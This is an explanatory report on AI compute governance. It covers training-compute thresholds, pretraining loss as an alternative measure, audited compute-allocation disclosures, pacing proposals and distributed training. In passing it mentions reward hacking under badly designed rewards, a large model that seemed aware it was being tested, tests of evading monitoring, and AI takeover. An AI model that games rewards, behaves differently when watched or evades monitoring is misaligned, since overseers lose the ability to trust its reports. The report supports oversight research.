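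Models can learn from text written by other models, which is called synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text that GPT-4o had generated, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. That is an unusually high share. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and President Biden's order did not, but neither would count the far larger amount used to train GPT-4o. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, also had models write whole practice environments for reinforcement learning, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules.

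The usual count of training compute also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers gave a strong reward model much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### More computing at the time of use

A trained model can often do more if it uses more computing power on a task. This extra computing, called test-time compute, may go into one long attempt, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or into several separate attempts. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the effect. AISI gave models different token limits for each task and estimated their time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the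 task takes a skilled person.

On cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million. Newer models also gained more from a higher limit than older ones, so the upward trend in time horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

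This extra computing is tiny compared with a training run. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, leaving aside attention. That is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the arithmetic alone would take one H100 about seven hours. An auditor has no realistic chance of noticing it, although running 100,000 such tasks at once would again take a large cluster.

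The gains are largest where a model can check its own results, for example by running code or testing an attack on a computer system, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Tools can also extend what a model does without further training. For example, Anthropic's coding product Claude Code gives the model access to outside programs and databases.

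### The disclosures of late 2026

Until recently, outsiders could only estimate how much compute went into training the strongest models, because companies kept the figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

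Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms, which he said had driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. The word "most" leaves open the possibility that the very strongest Claude models used more. Still, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the Claude models that overtook it used less than a fifth as much. A reduction of that size in about a year is consistent with published rates of algorithmic progress.

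The disclosure is a problem for the state laws, which would not count most of these models as frontier models. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believed its training was more efficient.

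A month earlier, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as previously, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

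METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Training compute may well have kept growing, and some of the progress surely came from that growth. But it did not grow any faster than before, so something else must explain the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

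The size of the acceleration is less certain than its cause. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said this was partly for commercial reasons and partly because the details would show other developers how to go faster.

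An auditor who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training runs would have missed this acceleration. The acceleration may also mean that thresholds now become outdated faster than the table suggests. If AI assistance doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would rise from sixfold to 36-fold, a rate nobody has measured, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in less than eight months.

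### Pretraining loss as a replacement

If the number of operations is a poor guide, an auditor could try to measure how much the model learned from them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), arguing that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss. This loss is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other.

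Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 0.732. If these use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% to 48%.

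Loss has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because it falls whether a developer uses more compute or better algorithms. If a company matched a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using a tenth of the operations, the two models would have roughly the same loss. Loss also doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Its biggest weakness is that it ignores everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and comparing loss with AECI scores. 机器之心 gives these values for four OpenAI models:

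| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These examples also count against compute thresholds, since GPT-4.5 was the larger model and its pretraining probably took more FLOP.

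Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. For instance, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training and recover the lost performance later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

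Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. He considers this more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misaligned behaviour became rarer as pretraining increased, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since the largest model also seemed most aware that it was being tested.

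Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token differs even between equally good models. Microsoft avoided this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, and measured a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested in a post reprinted in the newsletter thezvi that companies might instead report loss per byte of text.

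Larsen and colleagues, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. They worry mainly that researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or the limit was relaxed, capability could jump quickly.

Loss is also harder for an auditor to measure than compute, since counting the developer's chips can give an upper limit on compute. To measure loss, the auditor needs test text that the developer hasn't trained on and access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The auditor also has to wait until pretraining is under way.

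### What compute can still tell an auditor

More compute still produces a better model when the methods stay the same. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10% on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training. More compute remains an advantage as algorithms improve, because a company that finds a method twice as efficient can use it on the same number of chips and get a stronger model. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers who spend most on compute.

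This argument works well for comparing one developer's models but less well for comparing models from different developers. If one company trains five times as efficiently as another, its run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model as capable as one its rival would need 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then miss the first company's model but cover a weaker one that the rival trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish's remarks suggest that such gaps in efficiency exist, though no outsider has measured them.

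Regulators could lower the threshold, as Anthropic recommends. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year, or 25 months at threefold. They would have to keep cutting it to keep pace, and it would eventually cover models well behind the frontier. Three years of sixfold annual cuts would bring 10²⁶ down to 4.6 × 10²³, just low enough to cover Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³), which was hardly a frontier model. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far could instead miss capable models. With Grok 4 as the largest, it would be 5 × 10²⁵ and might miss some of the Claude models that have since overtaken Grok 4.

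Capability tests can make up for some of these failures, because they measure the finished model and so include the effects of reinforcement learning, distillation and better algorithms. But they come late, and AISI's results show that a test can badly underestimate a model if its token limit is too small. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and checks on how much AI is speeding up research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies, and have each new model wait some days before helping to develop its successor. Compute has a modest role in such a scheme, much like the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed. A large planned run is a good reason to look at a developer early, but developers can't show that a model is safe by pointing to a small training run.

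Compute also matters outside the final training run. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In principle, limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this by listing 36 innovations used in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the compute used to develop each. He found that about half would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

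Barnett's figures come from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and much of the testing at large scale. The innovations therefore took more compute than these figures show, though researchers short of chips would have used less. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a typical one in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute would hold Anthropic back over the next year, although it wasn't confident about this.

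The late-2026 disclosures weaken the case for a 10²⁶ threshold more than the case for monitoring clusters. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For now, runs of that size take thousands of accelerators. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with the best methods could match the results of the smallest of these runs 15 months from now with about 290 H100s instead of 2,900.

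## The case for accounting for all of a company's compute

The methods that make training compute a poor guide to capability also run on chips, as do the experiments that lead to better algorithms. An auditor who asks what every chip in the company is doing could detect this work, which an audit of only the largest training run would miss.

AI-run research strengthens this argument. Human researchers can think without accelerators, but AI agents run inference on them whenever they plan an experiment or write code. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had been leading 26% of the company's AI research and development since August, and that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were working at once on its internal platform. As agents do more of the work, the compute a company uses for research becomes a better measure of how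 much research it does.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) already lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify immediately or in the near future.

### Why watching training runs is not enough

The AI Futures Project turned this idea into a detailed proposal in November 2026. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The purpose is "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

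Lifland argues that even a simple limit on training runs requires accounting for all of a company's compute. Suppose a government requires companies to get approval before any large run. An auditor can watch the approved cluster, but the company might be training an unapproved model on other chips. The auditor therefore has to check that the chips in view are doing what the company reports and that the company has no others. The same applies to a rule that companies must wait before using a new model internally, since the auditor has to know that none of their chips are running it. Lifland makes an exception only for extreme measures, such as switching the chips off.

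Lifland's other main argument, which Larsen and colleagues also made about limits on loss, is that better algorithms would pile up unused. Lifland calls this a "software overhang". At the sixfold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a company that stopped large runs for a year could get six times as much out of the same training compute afterward. Thieves could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Lifland therefore prefers to limit compute for research as well as for training.

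This argument depends on the assumption that research needs a lot of compute. Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Limiting research compute would do little to slow innovations that need so little of it, although it would also limit the number of AI agents looking for them. Lifland has only medium confidence in the whole argument.

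### How the disclosures would work

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure. First, the company builds a database of every job its chips run. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time, along with details that depend on the type of job:

| Type of job | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
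| Inference for customers | Customer's key or login, model, tokens, whether the data feeds into training, and usually the transcript |
| Inference for staff | Internal key, model, tokens, whether the data feeds into training, any research jobs it launched, and usually the transcript |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, the jobs it watches, and usually the transcript |

Agents can launch experiments and other agents. The links between jobs let an auditor trace a large experiment back to the agent that started it.

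The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio it uses can change the result. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, which helps mainly with inference. A company with 100,000 H100s in research and 100,000 H200s serving customers devotes 50% of its compute to research if an H200 counts as one H100, but 42% if it counts as 1.4. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

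Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, generating or filtering data, experimenting with algorithms, and running any internal inference that supports these. The category is deliberately broad, so a project that improves both safety and capabilities is included.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle because chips are broken, held in reserve or not yet in use. Without this estimate, the totals can't balance. A company with 100,000 identical chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available over two weeks. If its database accounts for 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million, or 7%, must be idle time.

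Dean and Larsen give an example of the resulting disclosure and a second version in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities work. The figures are hypothetical.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
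| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error rate and an account of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute reported outside that category belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, a single report would include a misclassified project only 45% of the time, but at least one of four consecutive reports would do so 91% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

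Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give a company strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error around 6% even then, though this figure does not come from a trial.

An error of 6% is small for a public statistic but large for checking compliance with a limit on training. If it means 6% of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have 60,000 of them doing something other than what it reported, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in a hundred days.

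### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has already released a little of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much research AI does and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026.

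EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) and Infobae both report the estimated 6% figure, but they disagree about what a second figure measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, while Infobae reports that 12% of the compute used in AI-driven work went to safety. Confusion between two such different quantities shows why a disclosure needs standard categories.

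The 6% figure is also hard to interpret. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models, so a small share of the chips may support a larger share of the researchers. The company counted alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as safety work, but some of this might not qualify as safety work under Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities.

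Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates from the company's filing for its stock-market listing that at most 27% of this went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share for serving customers was as high as 44%.

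These figures closely resemble Dean and Larsen's example. If safety took 6% of the 66%, it would be about 4% of Anthropic's total compute, the same share as "other research and development" in the example. But the match is rough, because the filing reports dollars instead of chip-hours and covers six months, while the safety figure covers one week. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between uses, so outsiders can't recalculate the split.

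### A cap on capabilities research

Once auditors can verify the shares, a company or government could limit them. Larsen and Dean's announcement, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), considers capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly speed up that research.

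A simple calculation gives a similar result. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.4. Anthropic's spending on compute grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If a company's total compute kept growing at that rate, its research compute would return to its old level after about 13 months, and would stay 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. If total compute doubled each year, the lag would be more than two years. The calculation ignores improvements in algorithms, and growth in spending is only a rough measure of growth in compute.

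A cap on shares therefore gives extra time but doesn't stop growth. Larsen and Dean think one year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to put a more durable policy in place. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. The size of the cap also affects how much auditing errors matter. If the 6% error applies to total compute, a company that reports 15% could really be at 21%, which is 40% over its 15% limit.

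Others would act only if the danger became clearer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as spreading the benefits of existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the same plan and say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They want preparations that would be worthwhile even if the risks never appear.

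This approach avoids slowing AI unnecessarily, but someone has to judge when the risk is high enough. An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, says a system based on assessed risk would be ideal if governments ran it well. It warns that such judgements are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A fixed share of compute is a cruder rule but leaves less room for judgement.

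### What auditors can see now

Auditing a company's compute requires people inside the company with access to its records. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

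Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

METR's access looks broad enough to check at least some compute figures, and Anthropic has said that its embedded evaluators will monitor measurements like those it published in September. Publishing the evidence may be harder, since Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, accepted that the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic's pace of progress made the report harder for others to check.

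OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the four firms may see, which includes versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The list doesn't mention records of compute use. METR's work concerns alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, rather than how the company divides its chips.

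The terms are also narrower than at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo has access only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

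*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. For compute accounting, the biggest gap is that assessors see only selected models and periods, so they can't perform Lifland's second check, which is to confirm that the company has no other chips doing something else.

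Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it says the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators appoint bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

### Definitions, customers and rented chips

Dean and Larsen admit they can't define "capabilities" work precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make its models much stronger using compute it counts as something else. But ordinary projects can be hard to classify. At OpenAI, Goodfire will analyse models during training runs for both debugging and alignment. Debugging a training run helps produce a better model, so the broad definition would probably put this safety project under capabilities. A company with a strict cap might then cut useful safety work to stay within it.

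Privacy limits what an auditor can check about customers. Some pay for "zero data retention", so the AI company doesn't keep their conversations, and Dean and Larsen would not log those transcripts. The auditor would still know which account used which model and for how many tokens, but not what the work was. METR has no access to customer data at Anthropic. A cap makes this problem worse. In the example with pacing, serving customers takes 51% of compute instead of 19%, so the category that auditors can inspect least becomes the largest. Technical checks on the chips might help by showing what kind of job is running without revealing its content.

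Rented capacity complicates the inventory. Anthropic uses NVIDIA and AMD chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Tom's Hardware lists supply deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda and others. When demand exceeds this capacity, Anthropic buys more for short periods. An auditor would need complete records from every supplier to know how many chip-hours the company had available.

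On the other hand, a company that rents compute has less control over the evidence, because each supplier has its own invoices and usage records, which an auditor can compare with the company's database. But some suppliers are also competitors, so the auditor would have to keep the combined records confidential. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic warned investors about depending on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop rival models. The article also reports that Anthropic is building more of its own infrastructure, which would leave fewer outside records to compare.

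### Law instead of interconnect

Fast links matter much less to this case than to the case for watching large clusters. An hour of chip time counts the same in a single server as in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If a company split a run among eight sites with DiLoCo, all eight parts would appear in its database. The company and its suppliers give the auditor the list of sites, so the auditor doesn't need to find them from outside.

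The auditor does need legal backing. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully before signing. SB 53 is a weak starting point, though, because its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold may miss some frontier developers.

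Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier. A company that paces itself voluntarily may fall behind less careful rivals, but a law could bind every leading US developer. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures would reduce this problem, since rivals could trust a company's claim that it had slowed down.

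A law that covered all the leading US developers would still miss much of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used about 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies' share may grow much larger within a few years. Much of the remaining compute belongs to cloud companies and other businesses that aren't trying to build frontier models. But the records of five American companies would not reveal a secret project on someone else's chips, or a Chinese developer's next model.

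## How large spread-out training could become

Companies have already trained some of their leading models across several of their own sites, connected by fast private links. Training runs over the internet have been much smaller. The largest published one, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers should distinguish between the two. They call multi-site training "distributed", meaning that one organisation coordinates a run across several distant groups of chips, and internet training "decentralised", meaning that many owners contribute chips and no central body controls the run.

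*Agora* (2026), a paper on an internet training system from the company Pluralis, lists three assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware that one operator owns. Multi-site training relaxes the first assumption but can keep the other two. Internet training drops all three, so it is much harder to engineer.

Internet training is also harder to regulate. An auditor can ask the owner of a multi-site run for a list of its sites, and a government can order that owner to stop, but an internet run may eventually have no one in charge. Kryś and colleagues say that no project had become fully decentralised as of 2025, although Prime Intellect had made this a goal. Open runs are at least easy to notice. Covenant-72B's organisers needed strangers to contribute servers and would have struggled to recruit them in secret.

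### What Google and Microsoft do

Google has trained across several data centres since its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google split each copy of Gemini Ultra across the chips in one large group of TPUs, and used data parallelism, which tolerates long distances, between groups in different data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer chips. In both cases the copies synchronised at every step, so Google didn't need DiLoCo or a similar method.

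Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, but it lost little time overall. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93%, meaning that failures and recovery reduced the run's progress by about 7%. Goodput was 97% for Gemini 1.0, a smaller run.

Google hasn't said how far apart the data centres were. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 used two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on a single campus. If so, the run is weak evidence about training over long distances. NVIDIA ran a better test in May 2025, when it tried a similar strategy on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

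Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google's newer network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. These figures describe capacity and don't mean Google has used a million chips for one run. Google built the network because training now needs more power and space than a single data centre can offer, according to Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*.

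Microsoft gives a similar reason for linking its new data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that land and power have made it necessary to spread training over several places, and describes a network of sites working on one job. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for this network, some of it new and some that it already owned.

Neither company is replacing large clusters with small ones. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the Atlanta site alone holds 769,000 H100-equivalents, cost $24.1 billion, and supplies 636 megawatts to its computing equipment. Its chips could complete 26 separate runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. Epoch AI has followed the site in satellite images since workers began clearing the land in 2023.

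### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread a much larger run over the eastern United States. It chose 23 gas power plants with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, placed a hypothetical data centre beside each plant, and linked the data centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts, about as much as all of NVIDIA's AI chips at the end of 2024.

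That would power about 51,000 racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, or 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a hundred days, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagined using all of it to pretrain one model, because pretraining is the hardest part of training to spread out. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

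Whether the sites can keep up with each other depends on four numbers:

- Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps.
- A hundred days divided by 1.8 million steps leaves 4.8 seconds for each step.
- The gradient has 72 trillion values of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). At 6 petabits per second, it takes about 190 milliseconds to send.
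- Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre.

Synchronising therefore takes a little over 0.2 seconds, or less than 5% of a step. Even if the chips sat idle during that time, the 100-day run would take at most 105 days.

A link of 6 petabits per second has thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The $410 million total is only about 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

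Real networks may well cost more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Even $10 billion would add only about 4% to the cost of the buildings and chips in Epoch AI's design.

The assumption about batch size matters more than the price of fibre. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published research, and the largest batch it cites from a real run is DeepSeek-V3's 63 million. With batches of that size, each step would take about 0.27 seconds and synchronising would take nearly as long again, so the run would last about 180 days. But a company could recover much of the lost time by using low-communication training or by letting the sites exchange data while they compute, neither of which the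 design includes.

These links are also fairly fast. Split among the roughly 160,000 GPUs at an average site, 6 petabits per second gives each GPU about 37 gigabits per second, roughly a tenth of what an H100 gets on its data centre's own network. A company that can buy millions of accelerators can also afford these links.

### What multi-site training does to the rules

Even the smallest of the 23 sites in the design would have about 110,000 GPUs, with a combined peak speed of 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. That is more than five times the threshold for a large cluster in President Biden's executive order. An auditor who can find today's big data centres could find all of these sites.

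But looking at one site at a time would greatly understate the size of the run. An average site would need more than six years to do the run alone. An inspector who counted its chips and calculated the largest run it could finish in a hundred days would get about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when the site was taking part in a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A rule that defines a cluster as machines in a single data centre has the same flaw, which legislators could fix by adding up all the linked sites that work for one developer. The EU and state thresholds don't have this problem, because they count a model's training compute wherever the chips are.

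Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about spread-out training were overstated. They said only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power to train frontier models, even if the training is spread across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies could also share information about their customers so that nobody could split a large run among several providers unnoticed.

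They also argue that linking many smaller sites would require large fibre projects, which are easy to spot. This part of the argument is weaker, because Microsoft reused fibre it had acquired years earlier, and Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States has vast amounts of unused cable in the ground. Small sites that use low-communication training would need even less fibre. The concentration of chips in a few companies' hands is better evidence that multi-site training will remain traceable.

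### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI examined whether training over the internet could catch up with frontier training. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. The largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

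If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI estimates that it would take five and a half years, until mid-2031. The trends alone therefore only narrowly support "not this decade".

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop this growth. It estimates that compressing INTELLECT-1's updates further would allow a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times as much compute. Sending updates while the chips keep working might then double the model's size, quadrupling the compute. Together, these gains would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but only a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute.

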